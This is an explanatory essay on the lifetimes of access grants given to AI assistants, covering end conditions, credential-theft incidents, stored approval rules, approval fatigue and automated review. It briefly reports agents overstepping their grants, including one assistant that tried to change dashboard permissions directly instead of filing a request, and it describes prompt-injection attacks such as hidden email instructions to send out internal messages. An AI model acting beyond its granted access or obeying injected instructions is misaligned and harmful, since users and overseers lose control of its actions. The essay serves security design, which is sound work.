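# How long access grants to AI assistants should last

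## Access grants and the ways they end

An access grant is a recorded permission for a named agent to take certain actions on certain resources until a stated end. Shared computers have relied on grants for more than half a century, and for most of that time the holder was a person or a program with a fixed job. AI assistants now hold them too. An assistant can read mail, edit files or change databases only if a person or an organisation has given it access, and that access may last for one action, for an afternoon, or until somebody removes it.

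*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes et al., 2025) describes an AI agent as a model that works on computer systems for a user by calling tools repeatedly in a loop. If a user wants a summary of recent emails about an event, the model asks to search the mailbox, receives the results, asks for the text of a few messages, and finally asks to write to a file. Each request is a tool call. The model only produces text, and the software around it, called the harness, runs the calls and returns the results. In the coding assistant Claude Code, the model is Claude and the harness is Claude Code itself. Anthropic, which makes both, lists permission checks among the harness's jobs in its glossary.

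Claude Code enforces its permission rules itself rather than relying on the model to follow them. Anthropic warns that instructions in a prompt affect what the model tries to do but not what Claude Code allows. A user who types "only touch the database this morning" has therefore not set a time limit unless something outside the model enforces it.

Suppose an assistant spends a working day helping an operations manager at a retailer. From nine until half past five, it reads her calendar on and off to find free times. It sends a handful of emails in her name, most of them before lunch. At eleven, it writes once to the live production database behind the company's web shop, taking four minutes to correct the delivery dates of some late orders.

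### The four parts of a grant

A complete grant specifies who may act, which actions they may take, on which resources, and until when. The actions and resources are its scope. For the manager's assistant, the first three parts are easy to fill in, and the work gives some indication of when the grant should end.

| Who | Actions | Resources | When the work needs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant, for the manager | Read | Her own calendar | On and off, 9:00 to 17:30 |
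| The assistant, for the manager | Send | Email from her address | A few moments, mostly before lunch |
| The assistant, for the manager | Write | Delivery dates in the production database | 11:00 to 11:04 |

Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority* (2026) describes a similar record for a hypothetical employee, Emily, who asks an assistant to get her access to view a dashboard of a customer's usage. Her sign-in shows who she is and her request shows what she wants, but neither determines what the assistant may do. The workflow therefore records the assistant, Emily's account, the dashboard and the only action permitted, which is to submit one request for viewing access. The request system accepts that record once, and the authority expires if the assistant never uses it. A different dashboard or a higher level of access requires a new confirmation.

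A more formal version appears in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026). Each agent *i* holds a set of capabilities *Kᵢ*, and each capability is a tuple

*k* = (*ρ*, *ω*, *γ*, *τ*)

where *ρ* is the resource, *ω* the operation, *γ* a set of conditions that the action must satisfy, and *τ* the time-to-live, after which the system removes the capability from the set. The holder does not appear in the tuple because the set already belongs to one agent. Putting *τ* inside the definition has a consequence: a capability with no expiry is malformed, where a looser design would read the missing value as "forever". Time limits also pass down a chain. If an agent hands part of its work to another, the architecture requires *τᵢ₊₁* ≤ *τᵢ*, so an assistant with twenty minutes left on its database grant can give a helper twenty minutes at most.

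Few existing designs are this strict about ending access. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory and state between tasks, found that only 72 of the 435 works it covered dealt with authority. Those works offered ways to grant and check permissions, but almost no ways to revoke them during use or let them expire. Older agents could do without these because their permissions reset between tasks.

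### Approval, rule and credential

"I gave it access to my email" can refer to an approval, a stored rule or a credential, and each can have its own lifetime. The approval is a person's act at a particular moment, usually a click on a permission prompt, which the harness shows the user before an action that no current grant covers. The harness then stores a rule so that it doesn't have to prompt the user again. The credential is the key or token that the mail service accepts as proof that a request may go through.

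An approval covers only what the person saw when they gave it. In *An AI agent’s biometric approval needs an expiration clock* (2026), Tsipursky imagines an employee who approves a purchase of machinery after a face scan. Two minutes later, the agent finds a revised spreadsheet with a larger quantity and a new shipping address. The same employee is still at the desk, but she has not approved the revised order. Tsipursky argues that the earlier approval should lapse and that the agent should stop and ask again.

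How long an approval lasts depends on the harness. Before Claude Code runs a project's tests, its prompt offers a plain "yes" and a "yes, and don't ask again" for the command `npm test *`. The plain "yes" covers one run, while the other option writes a rule to a settings file. Anthropic's documentation states that this rule applies to future sessions anywhere in that code repository. An approval to edit files lasts until the session ends. Nearly the same keystroke can therefore grant access for one action, for one session or indefinitely. The asterisk also widens the scope, because the rule matches the test command with any options that follow it. Anthropic makes users less likely to approve more than they expect by offering "don't ask again" only where the prompt can show everything the rule would allow.

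There may be no human approval at all. Interactive Claude Code sessions in a terminal now start by default in auto mode, where a separate classifier model reviews most actions in the user's place.

The mail provider checks the credential and never sees the harness's rule. Anyone who holds a plain API key can use it, and Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* that the service cannot tell the intended agent from a compromised one holding the same key. OAuth is a standard that lets an application act on a user's account elsewhere without the password. Its tokens are better than plain keys because they carry a scope and an expiry, and a harness can often renew them. But a scope such as `email.send` does not specify the recipient or the task, and a token may still be valid after the task is over or expire in the middle of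 it.

The three lifetimes can end at different times, and a user is unlikely to notice. If the manager deletes the "send email" rule from her harness, the token stays valid, and any other program with a copy can still send mail as her. If she cancels the token instead, mail stops everywhere, but the rule remains in its file and applies again as soon as she reconnects her mailbox. Saltzer and Schroeder foresaw the general problem in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), a tutorial whose design principles security engineers still cite. Their principle of complete mediation requires a system to check every access for authority. They were sceptical of designs that save time by remembering an earlier check, because somebody must update every remembered result when the authority changes. A stored rule is a remembered check of this kind, and a token is in effect one too.

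### Prompt injection

A grant that outlives its purpose matters more because agents may not do only what their users ask. The best-known reason is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in content that an agent will read, to make it act for someone other than its user. In a July 2026 report on its model Claude Opus 5, Anthropic gives the example of an agent that is supposed to summarise an email containing hidden instructions to send out all recent internal messages.

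The weakness comes from how language models process text. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C compares it with SQL injection, an older attack that sends commands to a database through a web form. Engineers solved that problem by keeping commands separate from data. A language model doesn't separate them. It predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far, so a line in a job applicant's CV that tells the model to approve the candidate can work as an instruction. David C thinks it quite possible that there will never be a complete fix.

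Models have become much harder to fool with prompt injections. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian et al., 2026) describes a public competition with 272,000 attack attempts on 13 leading models. Every model was vulnerable, with attack success rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. On a later benchmark built from that work, Anthropic put the chance of a successful attack within fifteen attempts at 2.0% for Claude Opus 5 and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In a separate set of 129 browser scenarios, no attack succeeded against Opus 5 with extra safeguards on. These are good results, but an attacker can put malicious text on one public page and reach every agent that reads it.

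David C says the worst case of an injection is whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools, so the length of a grant affects the possible damage. Suppose a poisoned email reaches the manager's assistant at three in the afternoon. The worst case includes the web shop's order records if the database grant from eleven o'clock is still active, but not if that grant ended when the correction was done.

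A grant can do harm even without an attacker. The Biometric Update article opens with a test in which someone mentioned to an assistant that a dashboard's owner was away and the deadline was the next day. The assistant was supposed to file an access request but instead tried to change the permissions directly.

### Least privilege in scope and in time

The standard answer to both dangers is the principle of least privilege. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". They argued that a small set of privileges limits the damage from an accident or error and shortens the list of programs to examine after a misuse.

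The phrase "to complete the job" implies a time limit, since no privileges are needed once the job is complete. The same paper describes a file that its owner makes available only on weekdays between nine and four, and passwords with an expiry date or a limited number of uses, so that a stolen one soon stops working. *Least Privilege* (Gegick and Barnum, 2005), US government guidance for software developers, says explicitly that a subject should have the minimum rights necessary, for the shortest time necessary. The `sudo` command has long applied this idea on Unix systems. As *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) notes, it lets an ordinary user take on higher privileges for a specific task without keeping them.

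Unneeded time is the part of a grant's length when the work doesn't need the access. If the manager's database grant runs from 11:00 until she stops work at 17:30, it lasts 390 minutes. The work needs 4 of them, so the other 386 are unneeded. If the grant stays usable after the work no longer needs it, it is residual authority, a grant that has outlasted the situation that justified it. A calendar grant of the same length would have far less unneeded time, because the assistant keeps coming back to the calendar.

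Companies mostly give people permissions by role, such as "accountant" or "support engineer". According to *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026), they settled for this because nobody could set up an employee's access afresh for each task. An agent's task arrives as text that software can read, so a system can work out the agent's permissions when it assigns the task.

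Matching a grant to the task is hard because the task can change. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of an agent told to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site where programmers track their work. The right policy lets the agent open that issue and write in its comment box, and nothing else. If the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the agent needs to read but no longer needs to write. The system must derive a new policy when the agent's context may already contain text from strangers. Wiping the context first is secure, but the agent loses what it has learned. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) notes that a broad grant helps the agent finish but leaves it with authority that an injected instruction could use. The model can't be relied on to limit itself either. In an experiment cited in that paper, 6 of 11 agents picked a more powerful tool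 than they needed in over 30% of cases.

Narrowing a grant's scope does not by itself shorten the grant. *CreepScope* (2026) distinguishes scope from duration by comparing several arrangements, including an agent that holds everything its task requires from start to finish and one that holds a single capability for a single step. Among commercial products, Snowflake's *Secure AI Agents* describes limits on what agents may do in the company's databases. Its sample policy lets agents read widely but write only to a practice area, not to production. The policy sets no time limit, and it would block the manager's correction. To get her dates fixed, she would need an exception, and somebody would have to decide when it ends.

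### The list of endings

An end condition is the event or time at which a grant stops being valid. Nine cover nearly everything in use.

| End condition | When the grant stops | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Single use | After one action | A cinema ticket |
| Absolute limit | A fixed time after approval, whatever happens in between | Two hours on a parking meter |
| Idle limit | A fixed time after the last use or sign of activity | A phone that locks when nobody touches it |
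| Session end | When a login, a conversation or a running program closes | A visitor's badge that goes back to reception |
| Restart | When a program or machine restarts and loses its unsaved grants | An oven clock after a power cut |
| Day boundary | At a fixed clock time, for all the day's grants together | A bus pass that runs out at midnight |
| Task end | When the task is complete | A decorator who returns the house key after the last coat |
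| Disuse | After weeks or months without use | A library card that lapses after a year without a loan |
| Revocation | When someone ends the grant before its set expiry | A lost bank card that its owner cancels |

Designers often combine several limits, and the grant ends at whichever comes first. Suppose the manager approves calendar access at 9:00 with an absolute limit of eight hours and an idle limit of thirty minutes. The grant ends at 10:40 if the assistant last reads the calendar at 10:10, but it lasts until 17:00 if the assistant reads the calendar every quarter of an hour. An idle limit covers the case where a person has left the desk, and ending grants for disuse applies the same rule over a longer period to catch those that everyone has forgotten.

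An approval "for this session" may end sooner or much later than the person who gave it expects, because "session" has several meanings. In Claude Code, it means a conversation tied to a directory, which the user can close and resume later. Anthropic also offers cloud sessions that keep running after the user shuts the laptop. A login session at a mail provider is different from both.

The endings also differ in what a system must detect. A time limit needs only a clock, and a program can detect its own restart. Deciding that a task is finished takes judgement, and the agent may not judge this reliably, given that Surapani and colleagues treat language models as unreliable on authorization. They list task completion as one trigger for revocation, along with a leaked credential, a changed model or prompt, and an abnormal pattern of calls.

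Saltzer and Schroeder pointed out that when an owner withdraws access to a file someone is using, letting that person finish may be unacceptable, but cutting them off may badly disrupt their work. If the manager revokes the database grant at 11:02, when half the orders have been corrected, the shop shows new dates to some customers and old ones to the rest.

A grant that ends only when someone revokes it is standing access, which stays available whether or not anyone is using it. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) would allow standing access for routine tasks that are low in stakes and easy to reverse, and would limit sensitive access to the duration of the task. By that test, the assistant could keep standing access to the manager's calendar but not to her database. Email is harder to classify because most of what the assistant sends is routine, but none of it can be unsent.

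## What a long-lived grant puts at risk

The manager's assistant needed the production database for four minutes. If the grant had stayed open until half past five, she would probably never have noticed. The argument for closing it at 11:04 anyway is short:

1. Authority that nobody is using brings no benefit.
2. Someone can still misuse it.
3. The chance of misuse grows with the time a grant lasts and with the number of tasks it survives.
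4. So a grant should end when the need for it ends.

The claim about benefit holds for access that the work won't need again, such as the database grant after the correction, but it is weaker for the calendar. If the assistant reads the calendar at 10:10 and again at 10:25, the grant goes unused in between, but keeping it open avoids a second permission prompt. Companies also hold plenty of access that they no longer need. Microsoft's *Defending SaaS based applications against ShinyHunters OAuth abuse* (2026) describes how organisations create connected applications for temporary jobs and rarely remove them, so the applications keep their permissions. Microsoft's security software now lists applications inactive for 90 days or more so that administrators can decide whether to withdraw their access.

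The claim about growth is simple probability. Suppose each task carries an independent chance *p* that someone misuses the grant. Over *n* tasks, the chance of at least one misuse is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If *p* is one in a thousand, the risk is 0.1% for one task and 6.2% for 64 tasks. Risk accumulates over time in the same way if the danger is constant, so a 390-minute database grant carries about a hundred times the risk of a four-minute one.

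A time limit does not work equally well against stolen credentials, hidden instructions and outdated approvals. These risks are not constant, and the time a grant lasts is not interchangeable with the number of tasks an agent does under it. A thief can copy a credential when no agent is running, while hidden instructions can mislead an agent only when it is working. Even with no attacker involved, an honest agent can do harm because the facts have changed since the approval.

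The conclusion also assumes, though the list omits this, that the reduction in risk outweighs the drawbacks of ending the grant. This is clearly true for the database grant, because the correction is finished. If the agent will need the access again in ten minutes, it depends on how disruptive another prompt would be.

### Stolen credentials

Anyone who copies a plain OAuth token can use it until it expires or somebody revokes it. In August 2025, thieves did this on a large scale with tokens from Drift, a chat agent owned by the sales-software company Salesloft. Companies use Drift to answer visitors on their websites, and many had connected it to Salesforce, where they keep their customer records.

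Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft* quotes the company as saying that intruders had access to its GitHub account between March and June 2025, then got into Drift's cloud environment and took the OAuth tokens that linked Drift to its customers' other software. The thefts from Salesforce ran from 8 August to at least 18 August, according to Google's report on the campaign, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025). The thieves exported large volumes of records and searched them for passwords and keys to other systems. Enterprise Security Tech's *Google Warns of Massive Salesforce Data Heist via Salesloft Drift Integration* quotes Larsen as saying that Google knew of over 700 potentially affected organisations.

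Salesloft and Salesforce cut off the access on 20 August by revoking all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens. (A program presents an access token to a service and uses a refresh token to obtain new access tokens.) Larsen and colleagues found that the thieves had also used tokens from Drift's email integration on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. The 20 August revocation did not cover those tokens, and Google revoked them separately.

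One of the victims, Cloudflare (2025), an internet infrastructure company that used Drift on its website, published a detailed timeline. The thief first logged in to Cloudflare's Salesforce account on the evening of 12 August and spent hours on 14 August working out how the company handled support cases. After almost two days of inactivity, the thief came back, counted the cases, and on 17 August copied their text. Salesloft revoked the tokens on 20 August, and Cloudflare heard about the theft on 23 August. The stolen text contained 104 Cloudflare API tokens. The company replaced them all and found no suspicious activity connected with them.

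Revocation came too late for Cloudflare because somebody had to notice the theft first. An expiry date works even if nobody notices the theft, which is the best reason to set one on a credential that a thief might copy.

It is hard to tell whether shorter grants would have helped much here, because neither Larsen and colleagues nor Cloudflare gives the age of the stolen tokens. Cloudflare was still using the chatbot, so its grant was not residual authority, and a rule that ended unused grants would not have ended it. Short-lived access tokens would have made little difference if the thieves also had the refresh tokens.

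A theft in June 2026 fits the argument better. Klue, a market intelligence company, had created a credential for a prototype integration with another product, then dropped the prototype. Huntress (2026), a security firm that was one of Klue's customers, reports that the attackers seem to have got in with this "long-disused but still active credential". They then added code to Klue's systems that collected the OAuth tokens linking Klue to its customers' accounts. Klue noticed something odd the next day and quickly deactivated all its customers' tokens, but the attackers had already taken data, and Huntress's sales records appeared on a leak site on 22 June. If the credential had ended when Klue dropped the prototype, the attackers would have needed another way in.

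The closest case to one involving an AI assistant began in March 2026. Context AI offered a workspace where AI agents made documents and presentations and could act in users' other applications. An intruder got into the company's cloud environment and probably took some users' OAuth tokens. Context AI's *Security Incident Response Statement* (2026) reports that at least one employee of Vercel, a web hosting company, had signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions. According to Vercel (2026), the attacker took over that employee's Google Workspace account, then the employee's Vercel account, and eventually decrypted some customers' stored settings. Such settings can include API keys and database credentials.

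Context AI released the workspace in June 2025, so the employee's grant was at most about nine months old when the intruder attacked. The grant's scope probably mattered more than its age, because it gave a presentation tool wide access to a company account and would have been just as dangerous on its first day.

Some grants are harmful from the start. Microsoft describes a campaign in which callers posed as IT support and talked employees into approving a malicious application disguised as a Salesforce tool. A short limit would have reduced how long the attackers kept their access. But it would also mean more approval screens, and a person who clicks through several a day may be easier to persuade to approve a malicious one.

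### Misled agents and stored approvals

In a prompt injection, the attacker gets the agent to misuse its credential, so they don't need to steal it. The damage then depends on which actions the harness will run without the user's approval, and in some products the range of such actions grows as people do ordinary work.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Consent Outlives Context*, examined eight coding agents and measured this growth in the four that turn a user's approvals into reusable rules, which can outlast the session. They used harmless tasks from Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line exercises for agents. After a given number of tasks, they took actions from outside that history and checked which of them the stored rules would now allow. They call their measure conditional history exposure:

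CHE(*h*) = Pr[ *M*(*G*ₕ, *a*) = allow | *M*(*G*₀, *a*) ≠ allow ]

Here *a* is an action, *M* is the agent's permission check, *G*ₕ is the set of grants stored after *h* tasks, and *G*₀ is the empty set that a new user starts with. The condition on the right excludes actions that never needed approval. A value of 0.5 means half the actions that would have triggered a prompt on the first day would now run without one.

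The kinds of rule differ greatly in what they cover. The table's third column shows what each would cover if a user approved `npm install`, which installs the packages a project needs.

| Agent | What a stored rule matches | After approving `npm install` | Exposure after 64 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goose | The name of the tool | Any command that goes through the same tool | 1.00 |
| Gemini CLI | The program at the start of the command | Any `npm` command, including `npm publish`, which releases the project's code | 0.84 |
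| Codex | The opening words of the command | `npm install` followed by anything, such as the name of a new package | 0.12 |
| OpenCode | The exact command | `npm install` and nothing else | 0.11 |

Goose's exposure reached 1.00 after a single task. Command-line work mostly goes through one tool, the shell, so approving it once probably covers everything that follows. Gemini CLI started at 0.12 and rose to 0.44 after the second task. Approving a program for one use also approves all its other uses, and programmers rely on a fairly small set of programs, so the rules soon cover most of what they do. With Codex and OpenCode, a later command is covered only if it repeats an earlier one almost word for word, so exposure rises slowly.

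OpenCode and Codex had almost the same results, although OpenCode's rules look much stricter. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the outcome depends on both how precise a rule is and how much a user's later work resembles the earlier work. A person who runs the same thirty commands every week will eventually have approved all thirty, even under the strictest matching.

These figures count the actions that the rules would allow, whether or not an agent took them. They also give every action the same weight, so an exposure of 0.84 could include many harmless commands for listing files. And they apply only to approvals that the agent saves, so someone who approves one action at a time accumulates no exposure.

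Even so, in tests on six models, stored approval rules from earlier tasks raised the success rate of attacks by 0 to 35.1 percentage points. The rules let the harness run actions that would previously have triggered an approval prompt.

For this kind of harm, the number of tasks a grant carries over into matters more than the number of hours it lasts. An approval that lasts one busy hour may carry over into a dozen tasks, each with new documents and web pages for the agent to read, while one that lasts a quiet weekend may carry over into none. Tying an approval to its task prevents risk from building up across tasks, but the agent then has to ask again in the next task, even for the same action.

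### Approvals that no longer fit the facts

An agent can also do harm when nobody has stolen its credentials or tried to fool it. Suppose the manager's correction at eleven o'clock took the new delivery dates from a shared spreadsheet. At two, a colleague starts drafting next month's deliveries in the same spreadsheet. At three, a customer complains about a wrong date, and the assistant runs the correction again. Because the grant is still active and the command hasn't changed, no prompt appears, and the web shop shows customers the colleague's draft dates.

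The same problem occurred with Tsipursky's machinery order, which changed after the employee approved it. Zhang and colleagues explain how the problem arises in software. A person approves an action in particular circumstances, but the harness saves only part of what made the approval reasonable, usually the action and sometimes the resource. OpenCode's exact matching compares the text of a command but ignores the contents of the files the command reads. Programmers call a similar flaw "time of check to time of use", in which a program checks a condition and then acts after the condition has changed. This flaw can also occur when someone withdraws a grant between the check and the action.

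A time limit is a crude remedy for this. Tsipursky's order changed within two minutes, while permission to read a calendar may make sense for a year. Zhang and colleagues would prefer the harness to save the security-relevant circumstances with the approval, and to ask again if a change in them alters what the action means. The manager would then get a new prompt as soon as the spreadsheet changed. The researchers leave open how to identify those circumstances for every tool. Until someone solves that problem, a short grant at least limits how much the circumstances can change before a person checks again.

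### The machine-speed objection

A fifteen-minute limit may seem to protect nothing, because an agent can do its damage in seconds. In the Cloudflare theft, for example, the thief started the export at 11:11:56 and had finished by 11:15:18, so he or she could have done it four times in fifteen minutes. In *The Agent Access Model*, a proposal on Cloudflare's blog, Silverlock warns that an agent could read a database table and send it to an outside address before controls designed for human speed had reacted.

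The objection is right about what happens once misuse has begun. But the harm from a single misuse is only part of the risk. A rough formula separates the parts:

expected harm ≈ *r* × *T* × *H*

Here *r* is how often an opportunity for misuse comes up, *T* is the total time the grant is live, and *H* is the harm from one misuse. If an attack takes seconds, shortening a grant from all day to fifteen minutes reduces *T* but leaves *H* about the same.

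Suppose a poisoned email reaches the manager's assistant at a random moment between 9:00 and 17:30, and the assistant acts on it at once. If the database grant runs from 11:00 to 17:30, the email has a 76% chance of arriving while the grant is active. If the grant runs from 11:00 to 11:15, the chance is 3%. The shorter grant makes it much less likely that the attack can reach the database, but an email that arrives while the grant is active can do the same damage in either case.

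This reply assumes that the attacker can't wait. If the assistant reads the email at half past ten, the hidden instructions may still be in its context at eleven, when the database grant begins. The attackers at Klue didn't have to time their attack either, because their code collected customers' tokens. An intruder who stays inside a system can pick up each new token as it appears. In these cases, removing the intruder or clearing the assistant's context matters more than shortening the grants.

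Short windows also do little to reduce the risk of work that never stops. Drift had to answer website visitors at any hour, so it would have needed a steady supply of new tokens however quickly the old ones expired. By contrast, the manager's database grant is needed for only one short job in a whole day.

The thief exported the cases five days after first logging in at Cloudflare. A grant that expired within those five days might have prevented the theft if the thief could not renew it. Relying on that would be unwise, because a thief who knew about the limit could have skipped most of the preparation and copied the cases on the first evening.

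Reducing *H* takes other controls. One is a narrow scope, since an agent that can change only delivery dates can't delete the orders. Silverlock adds a mechanism called the Trust Ratchet, which can remove an agent's permissions during a task but never add any. In one example, a finance agent reads protected ledgers every night and posts a short summary to an internal channel. Before the system releases the ledger data to the agent, it closes the agent's routes to outside companies but leaves the internal channel open. After that, the agent can't send the ledgers to an outside address, however fast it works.

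Silverlock would combine the ratchet with credentials that expire when the task ends, often within minutes. The manager's assistant would benefit from both. If it had to read customers' complaints before correcting the dates, the system could block it from sending email once it had opened the order records, then end the database grant at 11:04.

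## What asking the user again costs

If a grant ends early and the agent needs the access again, the harness has to interrupt the user with another prompt. Suppose the manager's calendar grant covered a single use and the assistant read the calendar every 15 minutes. She would get more than thirty calendar prompts in a working day, and she would have answered eight of them before the database prompt appeared at eleven.

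Each prompt takes some of the user's attention. She stops what she is doing, works out what the assistant wants, answers, and finds her place again. How much this disrupts her depends partly on when the prompt arrives. The assistant also has to wait for her answer, perhaps for an hour if she is in a meeting.

Repeated prompts also weaken security by making people less careful, a decline known as approval fatigue. A prompt protects the database only if the manager might refuse it. If she approves every prompt without reading it, the assistant can do whatever it could do under a standing grant, and she still gets interrupted.

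Lost attention matters most in long tasks. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, which introduced the automated reviewer, explains that a user who must approve every file change and command can't start a large task and walk away. The load can be even heavier outside programming. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) gives the hypothetical example of a marketing analyst who tells an agent to reallocate an advertising budget. That instruction could trigger hundreds of calls within seconds to pause campaigns, adjust bids and transfer funds, too many for anyone to consider each one properly.

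### The 93% figure

The best-known figure on approval fatigue comes from Anthropic's engineering article *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which reports that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts. The article mentions the figure in one sentence, without giving the number of users, the period or the kinds of action involved. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites it as an example of approval fatigue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the figure had risen to 97% by August 2026.

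An approval rate alone doesn't show whether anyone was paying attention. Let *d* be the share of prompts that a user ought to refuse, and *c* the share of those that the user does refuse. If the user never refuses a harmless request, then

approval rate = 1 − *d* × *c*

An approval rate of 93% could come from a perfect reviewer who faces 7% bad requests, or from a poor reviewer who faces 50% bad requests and catches only 14% of them. Most of what a coding agent asks to do is routine, so even a very careful user would approve most prompts. The rise to 97% is just as ambiguous, because users may have become less careful or newer models may make fewer bad requests.

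Anthropic found that users rejected only 3% of prompts for single actions but 39% of plans, in which the agent sets out its intended work before starting. Users therefore don't approve everything, but they may reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, without having spotted any danger.

### Whether people notice a dangerous request

Measuring *c* directly requires knowing which requests are bad. Anthropic had a research vendor run a coding study with 1,053 paid professional testers in a test environment. The testers knew that it was an evaluation, but not what it measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

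The fall in the catch rate from 17% to 5% is consistent with approval fatigue, but testers approved about five in six dangerous commands even before they had much time to tire. They may have picked up the habit in their ordinary work, or they may have cared little about an environment that contained nothing of theirs. On these figures, fewer prompts per session would have raised the catch rate to about 17% at best.

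People say they are much more careful than this. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026, then ran a survey in which 107 people answered the questions about permissions. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. The respondents were volunteers describing their own behaviour, so they are probably less careful than they reported.

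The interviews help to explain the decline. One practitioner worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after a while because the requests were all alike. Another admitted to reading nothing when a deadline was three hours away. Even so, 76.6% of respondents said they check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully. If they do, the manager might still read a database prompt after a morning of calendar prompts. But Anthropic's testers approved plainly dangerous commands, which is a reason to doubt it.

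Salerno and colleagues conclude that software should not treat repeated approval as a stable preference, because people may approve out of habit or hurry. A harness that learned from the manager's clicks could turn eight careless approvals into a lasting grant she never meant to give.

Some users stop answering prompts altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) studied 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, mostly from GitHub issues, dating from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm and the rest demonstrated attacks or weaknesses. The researchers classified 100 reports by hand, had an AI agent classify all 290, and then reviewed its work.

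They found that failures of user review contributed to 105 of the reports. In 80, the agent's actions ran under automatic approval, which some users turn on to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, including some of those 80, a prompt appeared but didn't tell the user enough to decide. For example, a prompt to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code is in that file.

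These counts can't show how often automatic approval leads to damage, because hardly anyone reports a session that went well. User review was also the least common of the three sources of trouble the researchers identified, behind the model's mistakes, which contributed to 168 reports, and the harness's weaknesses, which contributed to 218. In the 31 cases with uninformative prompts, more careful reading would have helped little, because the prompts left out what the command would do.

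### Lasting approvals with narrow bounds

Users usually avoid prompts by granting a lasting approval. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule to let some shell commands run without a prompt, and the share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Many of these rules let the assistant run any code in a language such as Python, which in practice allows almost any action.

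Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, surveyed 21 production agents as of April 2026 and found that "always allow" choices and session-wide approvals only widen an agent's access. Just two systems, Cursor's administrator policy and OpenClaw, offered a way to narrow it. A tired user who clicks "always allow" on a bad action therefore also adds to the stored approvals that Zhang and colleagues found growing from task to task.

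Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026), in *Options, Not Clicks*, tried giving lasting approvals narrower bounds. Their system, ConLeash, sits between an agent and its tools. When the agent tries to search a sales folder, ConLeash lets the user allow, for example, searches of one file or of the whole folder. Later searches within those bounds run without a prompt, but a search of the user's home directory prompts the user again.

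In a test of ConLeash, 16 people each did three tasks with it and three with ordinary prompts that offered "Allow", "Deny" or "Always Allow". Before the experiment, 13 of them said they used "Always Allow" simply to dismiss prompts, and only 3 said they read prompts carefully. Lasting approvals made up 46.3% of decisions with ConLeash but only 13.3% with the ordinary prompts. ConLeash let 41.9% of tool calls through without a prompt because of earlier approvals, and 15 of the 16 people preferred it.

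The 13.3% is surprisingly low for a group who mostly said they used "Always Allow" to make prompts go away. They may have been more careful because researchers were recording their choices, or they may use the option only occasionally in ordinary work. They granted lasting access far more readily when it was narrow, which is encouraging. But a sample of 16 is small, and a new prompt when the assistant tries to go outside a folder helps only if the person thinks about it.

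ConLeash sets bounds on scope, but Li and colleagues note that its rules can't yet express a time limit such as "allow for today".

### The case for people and the case for automated review

If people approve almost anything, a model could review the agent's actions instead, but Wang and colleagues argue against leaving people out. Users' instructions are imprecise, and some of the context needed to interpret them is only in the user's head. If the manager says "fix the late orders", she may or may not mean the ones that a customer has asked to hold, and a better model would not resolve this. An automated reviewer is also a language model, so an attacker who can mislead the agent may be able to mislead the reviewer too. A rule that the user writes, such as one allowing reads in a single folder, leaves much less to interpret.

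They also appealed to industry practice. Of the 21 products they surveyed, 15 asked for approval while the agent worked, and none relied on a model to check actions against the user's intent. That argument soon became outdated because Claude Code made automated review its default in August 2026, but the point about missing context has held up better.

Wang and colleagues accept that permission prompts currently work badly. They answer the objection that human approval can't keep up with agents by pointing to the history of browser security warnings. Most people ignored the early warnings, and some experts wanted to abolish them. Researchers instead made the warnings clearer and less frequent, and more people heeded them.

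The opposing case rests mainly on a test in which Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 937 of 1,053 planted commands, or 89%. The reviewer stopped 800 commands that testers had approved, while testers refused only 6 that it would have allowed. The reviewer's performance didn't fall as sessions grew longer. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those with automated review. This comparison is weaker evidence than the test, because users chose their own mode and may have used the two modes for different work. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in both results.

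The design partly addresses the worry about misled reviewers. The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of the files and web pages the agent has read, so instructions planted in a web page can't reach the reviewer directly. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

The reviewer still makes mistakes. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls by Anthropic's staff, and it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had tried something dangerous that went beyond the user's wishes. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to, sometimes because the user had approved a similar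 action earlier, in effect treating a one-time approval as a lasting grant.

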